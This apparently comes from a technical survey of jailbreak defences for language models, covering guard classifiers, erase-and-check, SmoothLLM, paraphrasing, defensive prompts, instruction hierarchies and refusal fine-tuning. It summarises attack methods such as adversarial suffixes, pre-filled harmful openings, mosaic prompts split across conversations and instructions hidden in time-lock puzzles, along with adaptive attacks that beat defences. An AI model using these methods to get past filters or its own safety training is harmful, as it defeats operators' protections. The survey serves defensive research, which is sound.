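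### Guards on unfamiliar prompts

Most published scores are for classifiers trained and tested on prompts from the same sources. A classifier can then do well by recognising the source. If every prompt from one collection is an attack and every prompt from another is an office email, the classifier can tell them apart by their formatting.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how well prompt screening works on unfamiliar datasets. He gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained linear probes on the activations of a small Llama model. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn for testing. Three other models showed similar or larger drops. False alarms also varied widely on unfamiliar harmless text. At one fixed threshold, the probe flagged 0.4% of prompts in a collection of general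 instructions and 17.4% of Enron emails. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, and none closed the gap.

Fomin also ran ready-made guards on the same collection. The table below shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that each guard flagged. Llama Guard is Meta's larger guard model, and the last column is a general-purpose model that Fomin simply asked for a verdict.

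| Kind of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama 3.1 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

Llama Guard recognised nearly all the harmful requests but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks, so disguising a request evidently works on the guard as well as on the main model. Prompt Guard 2 had almost the opposite strengths, as expected from its narrow task. An operator that ran both and acted on either flag would have caught at least 97.4% of the harmful requests and 48.5% of the jailbreaks, with false positives between 3.0% and 3.4%. That is better than either guard alone, but about half the jailbreaks may still reach the main model.

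The 48.5% is also far below the 97.5% in Meta's own test. Part of the difference probably comes from the threshold, since Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts here, while Meta allowed 1%. Meta also did not design the classifier to catch the many jailbreaks that disguise a request without telling the model to ignore its instructions.

The general-purpose judge's results depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Fomin tested four versions on prompt injections. The version with the lowest detection rate caught 11% of injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts, while the version with the highest caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. A team that writes a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard should probably expect some of the same sensitivity and compare several drafts on its own traffic.

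Other researchers have used similar tests. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trains on all jailbreak types except one and tests on the one left out. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which examines classifiers that need less computing power, trains on four sources and tests on five others with different phrasing and structure. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) adds that guards with similar benchmark scores can fail on different attacks. Even a test on unfamiliar data uses fixed prompts, as Fomin points out, so it does not measure resistance to an attacker who adjusts the prompt until it passes.

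### Erase-and-check

An optimised string can make a classifier miss a request that it would otherwise recognise. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, found that 12 added tokens were enough to reduce a small classifier's detection rate to zero. Their defence, erase-and-check, removes tokens in the hope of recovering the original request. For strings added at the end of a prompt, it works like this:

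1. The operator chooses d, the length of the longest added string to defend against.
2. The filter checks the whole prompt.
3. The software deletes the last token and runs the filter again, then deletes the last two, and so on up to d.
4. If the filter flags any version, the software treats the original prompt as harmful.

Suppose the filter flags a request P, and an attacker adds 15 tokens to it. If d is 20, one of the shortened versions is P itself, so the filter will flag it. In general, if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags P + α for every added string α of at most d tokens. This guarantee includes fluent strings that a perplexity filter would miss and strings that nobody has invented yet.

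It also makes the certified detection rate easy to measure, because that rate equals the filter's detection rate on the bare requests. Kumar and colleagues obtained 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model they had trained for the task. The 100% figure comes from 120 requests in the same collection as the training examples, so it probably overstates how well the filter works.

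The number of checks depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. For a 100-token prompt:

| Where the added tokens may be | Filter calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 21 for d = 20 |
| In one block anywhere | Roughly 100 × d | About 1,800 for d = 20 |
| Scattered anywhere | The sum of C(100, k) for k from 0 to d | About 167,000 for d = 3 |

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of 100. On Kumar and colleagues' test prompts, DistilBERT took about 0.3 seconds per prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens. They also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught over 90% of attacks that put a string at the end of the prompt, in under 0.03 seconds, but it offers no guarantee.

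More checks also create more chances of a false alarm. "How do I kill a process?" is harmless, but the software also checks "How do I kill a", which can look harmful. Kumar and colleagues therefore included shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data, and it then labelled about 98% of complete harmless prompts correctly. A false positive rate of about 2% is still high for a large service.

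The guarantee is mathematically sound but narrow. It does not cover added strings longer than d tokens, or requests that the filter misses in their original form. More importantly, it assumes that the original request remains intact among the added tokens. If an attacker rewords the request, translates it or turns it into a role-play, deleting tokens will not recover the original.

### What the prompt does not reveal

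Even a very good filter can judge only the text it receives, so catching a request that builds up over several turns means reading the whole conversation. The operator then pays to recheck the early messages at every turn. Wang and colleagues identify such conversations, along with languages that are rare in training data, as weak points of existing guards. In their tests, an average of about 60% of attacks across nine sets got past Prompt Guard. The model behind it refused most of these, so only about 16% ended in a harmful answer.

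Checking the conversation history doesn't help if the attacker spreads the work over separate conversations. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. For example, a user can split a malicious program into parts that are harmless on their own and ask for each in a different context. A filter that judges each prompt separately can't detect this, because each prompt is harmless. The user has to know how the parts fit together, which rules out many beginners, though the model might help with that too. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a matter of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

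Main models often understand more languages than the filters that screen their prompts. Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages. The smaller version, whose base model was trained almost entirely on English, has an AUC of 0.995 in English and 0.942 across languages. Encoded text is harder still, because the main model may be able to decode text that the filter cannot, a gap in ability that Wei and colleagues warned about. The operator can block everything the filter cannot interpret, but this also blocks some code, mathematics and unusual languages, much as a perplexity filter does.

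### Impossibility results

Two groups have tried to prove that this mismatch has no general solution. Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Prompts can contain programs, so no filter can always tell whether the program in a prompt is harmful. The theorem requires unlimited memory, which real computers lack. Glukhov and colleagues accept this but point to virus detection, where judging what a program will do remains difficult in practice.

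Their second result applies to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer and that the user may know how to undo it. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it, so a filter that must rule out every disguised forbidden text has to block everything. Otherwise, it may as well allow everything. The proof does not extend to inputs. It also assumes that the filter must block a text whenever a secret code is possible, whereas an operator that accepts occasional errors can consider how likely such a code is.

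Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a result about prompts. Their filter may query the model while it is being built, but it has no access to the model's weights and runs much faster than the model. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction and hides it in the random choices that determine the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The decryption key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, such as

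$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way to solve the puzzle is to square a number t times in succession, and running more computers in parallel does not help. The attacker chose the primes and can use a shortcut. The model has time for all t steps, so it recovers the instruction and obeys it. The filter does not have time, and cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

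The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally consider plausible, and that there are many different innocent prompts to hide among. It also relies on a model built to find the puzzle, solve it and follow the hidden instruction. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. The theorem rules out a fast prompt filter that works for every conceivable model. It doesn't show that any model in use has this weakness, or estimate how long an attacker would need to find a jailbreak that works on a particular service. Whether that takes an hour or several months matters a great deal to an operator, especially one that closes accounts after repeated flags.

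Ball and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for output filters, in which even a filter that runs longer than the model can fail. This version matters only where harm is hard to recognise in the answer, as it might be in a complex business plan. They conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe, and that a filter as capable as the model would be pointless because people could use the filter instead. The second point is less persuasive when the operator trusts its model and worries mainly about its users. That operator could screen each prompt with a second copy of the model, at considerable cost, or use the main model's own activations, which the filter in the theorem cannot access.

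## Altering the prompt and enforcing the system prompt

Some defences alter every prompt, which avoids having to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones as a filter must. They aim to stop jailbreaks from working while keeping ordinary requests understandable. Others leave the user's text alone and add instructions around it. Neither approach changes the model's weights, so the bank could use most of these methods. But both rely on the main model to refuse harmful requests once the prompt has been altered or the instructions added, so they do little for a model with weak safety training.

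### SmoothLLM

Optimised strings tend to be brittle. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, tested strings that worked on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. After random changes to a tenth of the characters, the success rate fell below 1% for some types of edit. One set of edits may miss the characters that matter, so SmoothLLM uses several altered copies and takes a vote:

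1. The software makes N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy it randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters, by replacing scattered characters, replacing a consecutive block or inserting new ones.
3. The model answers every copy.
4. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not.
5. If more than half the answers are jailbroken, the software returns one of them at random. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

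Sending out an answer that the judge has labelled as jailbroken can make sense when the judge is as crude as a search for a fixed phrase that signals compliance, because the vote then shows only whether the model usually complies. An operator with a judge that reliably detects harm would do better to block the answer.

With ten copies, the attack needs six harmful answers to win. If each altered copy of a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the attack wins with probability

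$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

| Success of one altered copy | Success after the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 97% |

Voting therefore works well against brittle strings, but it is worse than altering the prompt once and returning that answer when a jailbreak usually still works after the edits. Because p varies between prompts, its average can also mislead. If a fifth of an attacker's prompts work after every edit and the rest never do, the average is 0.2, but voting leaves the success rate at 20%.

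Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee for strings that always fail once k or more of their characters change. Their attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If five changes are enough to make the string fail, it fails in about 99% of the altered copies. Real strings may not have such a sharp threshold, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate instead.

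SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of optimised strings to below 1% on both models when it used more than six copies and replaced scattered characters. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in readable prose. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, found that PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4, though it fell from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. Hand-written jailbreaks still worked on Vicuna 64% of the time, down from 79%.

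Ten copies require ten times as many model calls. The operator can run them in parallel, but can't show the user anything until the vote ends. Robey and colleagues point out that an attacker needs roughly 256,000 model calls to find one string, far more than the defence uses on a prompt. However, the attacker may be able to reuse the string, while the operator must run the extra copies on every harmless message too. A service with 10 million requests a day would make 100 million calls, nearly all of them for harmless messages. Using two copies is a compromise that only doubles the number of calls. Both copies must produce a harmful answer for the attack to succeed, and this reduced the success rate on Vicuna from 98% to about 14%.

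The edits also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The problem would be worse for the bank, because changing one digit of an account number or a loan amount changes the question. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids most of the loss by answering the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. This variant seems unlikely to stop a brittle attack, because the attack fails on the altered copies, so the vote finds no jailbreak and the model answers the original prompt.

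### Rewording the prompt

Rewording can remove an added string without scrambling the request. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the copies and the vote but replaces the random edits with rewrites that preserve the meaning. Paraphrasing once is simpler and cheaper. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before three open models answered it. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests:

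| Model | Request with optimised string | The same after paraphrasing | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the string's effect and returned Vicuna and Guanaco to roughly their normal behaviour. Alpaca normally answered almost anything, so the defence achieved little for it. The small improvement came from GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

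Paraphrasing prompts with GPT-3.5 lowered answer quality by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. Part of the loss may have occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. A better paraphraser would probably make fewer such mistakes, but any paraphrase can lose details, which matters for code, legal wording and prompts with worked examples.

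Readable jailbreaks are harder to remove because a faithful paraphrase may preserve the role-play or the false pretext. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing reduced the success of hand-written jailbreaks from 79% to 15% on Vicuna but only from 58% to 47% on Qwen, another open model. PAIR's success on GPT-4 fell from 50% to 35%. Jain and colleagues also found that an attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can make an added string survive paraphrasing intact.

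Retokenisation changes how the software splits text into tokens without changing the text itself. "Studying", for example, may become "study" and "ing". An optimised string often relies on a particular sequence of tokens, which the new split breaks up. At the best setting, Jain and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna only from 79% to 52%. Vicuna also complied with 11% of plain harmful requests instead of 6%, possibly because its safety training had used normally split text. Paraphrasing did far better on the same model, so there is little reason to choose retokenisation. The bank would also need control over the host's tokeniser.

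In back-translation, described in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), the main model first responds as usual, and a language model then infers a prompt that could have produced that response. The inferred prompt is usually plainer, because the response contains the harmful content but not the trick that obtained it. If the main model refuses this plainer prompt, the software refuses the original one too. This can work against fluent jailbreaks that survive paraphrasing, but each answered prompt takes two further model calls. The defense also fails if the main model would answer the plain request anyway.

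### Reminders and optimised defensive text

A self-reminder is about the simplest defence an operator can add. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put a sentence before and after the user's message telling the model to be responsible and not to produce harmful content. They combined 58 jailbreak prompts with ten harmful instructions and measured these average success rates:

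| Model | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

Vicuna benefited least, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in the human values that the reminder relies on. ChatGPT's scores on standard language tasks barely changed, but those tasks have short, fixed answers and may not reveal changes in how the model writes. In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a judge compare Llama 2's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's. Adding a self-reminder reduced Llama 2's win rate from 81% to 65%.

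An operator can also put a few harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message to show the model how to respond. Zhou and colleagues found that such examples reduced the success rate of the PAIR attack from 50% to 10% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 27% on Vicuna.

Both methods use text that a person wrote. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), Zhou and colleagues' own defence, searches for better text automatically. It looks for a short suffix s, to follow the user's message, that solves

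$$\min_s\left[-\log p(\text{refusal}\mid a^*(x),s)\right],\qquad a^*=\arg\max_a p(\text{compliance}\mid a(x),s)$$

Here x is a harmful request and a is a jailbreak applied to it. The search picks the jailbreak most likely to get past the current suffix, changes tokens in the suffix to make a refusal more likely, and repeats. Zhou and colleagues took only a few hours to optimise a 20-token suffix on Llama 2 using 25 harmful requests. With the suffix in place, PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 50% to 6%. On a broader benchmark with six attacks, four of which the search had not used, the average success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%.

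The suffix is gibberish, like the attacks it defends against, so an operator that also runs a perplexity filter must apply the filter before adding the suffix. Xiong and colleagues' Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) searches for readable text instead. A language model rewrites a starting sentence into many versions, and the software scores each by how likely it makes the defended model to refuse jailbreaks and answer harmless requests helpfully. It then swaps synonyms and sentences among the best versions and rescores them. On Llama 2, the resulting text reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 51.5% to 3.8% with no loss of answer quality. On Mistral, an open model with weaker safety training, the rate fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, but the share of answer-quality comparisons the model won fell from 90% to 75%.

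Even when a defensive prompt is readable, it may not be clear why it works. The best sentence for Llama 2 was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question", which does not mention safety. It probably exploits a quirk of Llama 2, so it is a poor basis for protecting other models.

Attacks adapted to the defence did much better. DPP's average attack success rate rose to 15.9% on Llama 2 and 46.9% on Mistral, and RPO's reached 52.6% on Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues had reported that RPO held at 0% on Llama 2 even when an optimiser attacked the suffix directly. Xiong and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result is more informative, because the optimised strings in Zhou and colleagues' test had worked only 2% of the time on Llama 2 without any defence, which left RPO little to prevent.

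More recent results are much weaker. In tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, Luo and Han found average relative reductions in attack success of 18.1% for self-reminders, 12.1% for refusal examples, 2.2% for RPO and 2.1% for DPP. Xie and colleagues' figures for the same two models amount to reductions of 20% and 71%. The choice of attacks probably explains much of this difference. All but one of Xie and colleagues' 58 jailbreak prompts used a persona exempt from the usual rules, while Luo and Han left persona attacks out because newer models already resist them. Luo and Han also gave the attacker several attempts at each goal. They measured answer quality on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o instead, where the average loss ranged from 1.5% to 16.3% depending on the defence. A self-reminder is still easy to try, but the bank shouldn't expect the reductions reported in 2023.

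### Training a model to rank its instructions

Reminders have limited effect because a system prompt is only text. Markers separate it from the user's message, but a model gives it more authority only if it has been trained to. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the position of an instruction made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, even though a linear probe on its activations could predict which instruction it would follow.

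*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training models to follow an explicit ranking of instructions: system messages first, then user messages, then text from tools such as a web search. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if that instruction is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If they conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

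Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI generated two main kinds of training example. For instructions that fit together, a language model wrote a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, a language model wrote a system message with a rule, such as never giving legal advice, and then a user message meant to break it. The researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the user's instruction, or to give another answer that kept to the rule.

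In some tasks, the model should not follow any instructions from the user. If the system message asks for a translation, the model should translate a command in the user's text rather than carry it out. To create training examples of this behavior, Wallace and colleagues warned a model not to follow instructions in the text, then used GPT-4 to discard cases where the model followed them anyway. They trained on the remaining answers without the warning, so that the model learned to behave as if the warning were always there.

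They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version given similar training without them. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Simply describing the ranking in the system message was much less effective. The model trained on the examples followed harmless user instructions almost as often as before on most tests, but refused more of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

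Later work has added levels and harder training examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalises violations at the top more heavily. OpenAI put developers, such as the bank, between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the resulting rule in terms of sets:

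$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\emptyset\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

B₀ is the set of all possible answers, and Cᵢ is the set of answers that the i-th source allows, with the system message as the first source. Each source can narrow the set left by the sources above it but cannot widen it. For example, a user may ask the bank's assistant to answer in French but cannot bring back a subject that the bank has ruled out.

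Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on easy tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, so that a failure would reflect the conflict between instructions and not the difficulty of the task. During training, an attacker model tested messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, revised them based on the results, and submitted a final one. A short program then graded GPT-5-Mini's answers. Some tasks involved information that only looked secret, such as a password that the system message described as public, and refusing these counted as a failure. Leaving these tasks out lowered the model's helpfulness score on safety tests from 77% to 61%.

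Grading answers with a program also avoids a weakness of model-based judges. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judge models tended to prefer answers that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On examples with frequent conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Training on their verdicts could teach a model to put the user's instructions above the system prompt. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also uses answers that a program can check, and trains models to reason about how the system and user instructions relate before they respond. But its attacks are fixed in advance, which Guo and colleagues consider less demanding training.

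### How well current models keep to the ranking

A test of the instruction hierarchy has to distinguish a model that obeyed the wrong instruction from one that could not carry out the right one, since either failure can produce invalid output. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) draws this distinction, and *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) builds it into a test of nearly 79,000 cases in six languages. The test presents each task once with only the higher-ranked instruction and once with a conflicting lower-ranked instruction added, and the drop in performance measures the effect of the conflict. It also varies the languages of the two instructions, so a builder can check whether a system prompt in English still overrides a user's instruction in another language.

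Before the training, GPT-5-Mini obeyed the higher-ranked instruction an average of 84.1% of the time across 16 tests. Guo and colleagues' training raised this to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the model, revising their attempts as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 compared with 33). Adding a second check on the output reduced the success rate to 7.1%. The training slightly lowered the share of comparisons that the model won against an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

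Guo and colleagues also tried the older prompt-based methods on both the original and the trained model. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. On the trained model, the prompt-based and output-based additions they tested did little for robustness and reduced capability more, and some made the model less robust. An operator that already has a reminder in its prompts should therefore test it again when the host updates the model.

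### Operator's rules and harmful answers

A model that ranks its instructions perfectly can still give a harmful answer. Suppose the bank's system prompt sets a friendly tone and forbids the assistant to promise a loan. A request for ransomware contradicts neither rule, so the ranking gives the model no reason to refuse. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often don't conflict with earlier instructions, because they target behaviour that the model learned in training.

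Their model nevertheless became over 30% more robust to jailbreaks, without any jailbreak examples in the new training data. The ranking itself was probably not responsible, because the jailbreaks in that test were in the system message, which a model that only ranked its sources would have obeyed. The training may instead have made the model more suspicious of manipulative wording in general, which would also explain why it refused more harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

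The operator can write a safety policy into the system prompt, so that a harmful request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. Guo and colleagues did this and found that unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% with the original model to 0.7% with the trained one, which remained helpful. However, the test used difficult conversations resembling real traffic, not attacks adapted to the policy. The paid attackers' 11.7% success rate is not a jailbreak rate either, because they were trying to break rules such as keeping a PIN secret.

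A policy in the system prompt also protects only against people who cannot edit it. A company that hosts a model can put its policy above the instructions of customers like the bank. But someone who downloads the weights writes the highest-ranked message themselves, and a model that follows the hierarchy will put their instructions above everything else in its input.

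## Fine-tuning the model to refuse

Prompt-based defences depend on the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained only to predict text largely lacks that tendency. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Llama 2 on the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse, gave none.

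### Examples and preferences

Developers usually train refusals in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, uses examples that pair a request x with a good answer y, which is a refusal when the request is harmful. Training adjusts the weights to minimise −log p(y | x), which makes each good answer more likely. The examples include no bad answers, so the model learns to produce refusals without being trained on how they compare with worse answers.

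The second stage uses comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here r is the reward model's score, and the second term penalises the model π for moving away from its starting version. β sets the size of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In training from AI feedback, a language model makes some or all of the comparisons, which reduces human labelling.

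Although the formula has no term for refusal, the model learns to refuse because the judges prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. It will learn a cruder rule if that earns the same reward. If every training prompt with the word "bomb" is harmful, for example, the model can earn the same reward by refusing any prompt that contains the word. Developers therefore mix in harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and reward the model for answering them. In its system card for the reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) gives the example of a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish, which the model should fulfill.

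The developer also has to decide how much a harmful answer should cost relative to an unnecessary refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe several approaches. Anthropic's Constitutional AI mixes signals for helpfulness and harmlessness, and changing their weights moves the balance. Safe RLHF treats harm as a cost with a limit, so that training maximises

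$$R-\lambda\,(C-d)$$

where R is the average helpfulness reward, C the average harm and d the permitted level. The multiplier λ rises while C is above d and falls when it is below, so the developer sets a limit instead of guessing a weight. OpenAI's rule-based rewards break the policy into separate clauses and score each one, which makes it easier to correct one kind of mistake without changing everything else.

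### How deep the training goes

Refusals tend to begin the same way. Llama 2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests. Qi and colleagues suspected that training had changed little beyond these openings, and they measured the change at each position in an answer. They paired the 330 requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave both the base and the trained model the first part of each answer, and compared their predictions for the next token:

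$$D_k=\sum_{w}p_{\text{trained}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every possible token w at position k, and D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment".

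A model can pass an ordinary test even if safety training has changed only the start of its answers. Suppose training cuts the probability of the first harmful token from 50% to 0.01% and leaves the rest of the answer alone. The whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely, but once that first token is in place, the model continues as if it had never had safety training. Base models, which have had no safety training, also gave far fewer harmful answers when Qi and colleagues started the answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma.

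Both stages of training encourage this. Human writers don't produce examples that begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely generates the harmful beginnings it would need to learn to recover from.

Qi and colleagues' repair supplies those missing examples. Each consists of a harmful request, a piece of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. They trained Llama 2's chat version further on 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and half the time it followed between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers made up 80% of the training objective by weight, to keep its normal behaviour in place. The attack success rates were:

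| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised strings, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised strings, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The results in the first two rows are the least surprising, since 5 and 40 tokens are within the range used in training. The improvement on optimised strings is better evidence that depth matters, because the new training examples contained no such strings. However, nearly a fifth of those attacks still worked.

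The same measurement suggests a way to protect refusals when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model. Training Llama 2 on a harmless set of dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones, the rate rose only to 3.2%. The summaries were nearly as good, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7, but the constraint lowered accuracy on school mathematics by about four percentage points. If the bank fine-tunes its assistant on customer conversations, the host could apply such a constraint without inspecting every example. On Gemma, however, the three harmless datasets barely weakened refusals even without the constraint, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

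Llama 2 and Gemma are small models from 2023 and 2024, but later research has largely supported the finding. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to a language model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and suggests that this tendency causes weaknesses beyond the opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with standard DPO on three models. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed the text between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer averaged 9.0 for training in stages and 3.3 for standard DPO. So the shallowness comes from particular training methods, and better ones can reduce it.

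*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examines the activations there. These activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than those at the last generated word, and increasingly so as the answer gets longer. A model that has started a harmful answer can therefore still have a strong internal signal that the answer is harmful, but that signal doesn't reliably make it stop.

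*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to write an assessment of the request and commit to a decision before it answers. Most of the change from training falls in the assessment and around the decision, and fades afterwards. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. This confirms that the decision matters, but it also means that the reply's safety depends a good deal on one point in the text. Training also made the reply somewhat safer independently of the decision.

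*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which refusal depended on a small fraction of a model's internal components. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions against concluding from such findings that safety training only adds a thin filter to an otherwise unchanged model. The evidence comes from selected models and attacks, and finding the components behind some refusals doesn't show that everything a model has learned about safety is stored there.

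### Reasoning over a written policy

A model trained on examples and preferences never sees the policy that produced them and has to infer the rules. It also has to begin answering at once. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method, developed by Melody Guan and colleagues, that addresses both problems in models that write out their reasoning before they answer:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
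2. It gives the model safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the written policy, and records the reasoning and the answer.
3. A second model with access to the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted.
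5. Reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning, with rewards from a model that can read the policy.

No person has to write the answers or the reasoning. Leaving the policy out of the prompt also saves the computing time of processing it with every request. However, changing the policy requires new training, whereas a guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard can process the new version without retraining.

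OpenAI illustrates the method with a request for help in evading the police, written in a simple letter-substitution code with an instruction not to show the decoded text. The model decodes the request, identifies the trick, finds the rule against helping with crime and refuses. Reasoning can thus avoid the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues describe, because the model turns the request into plain language before applying the rule.

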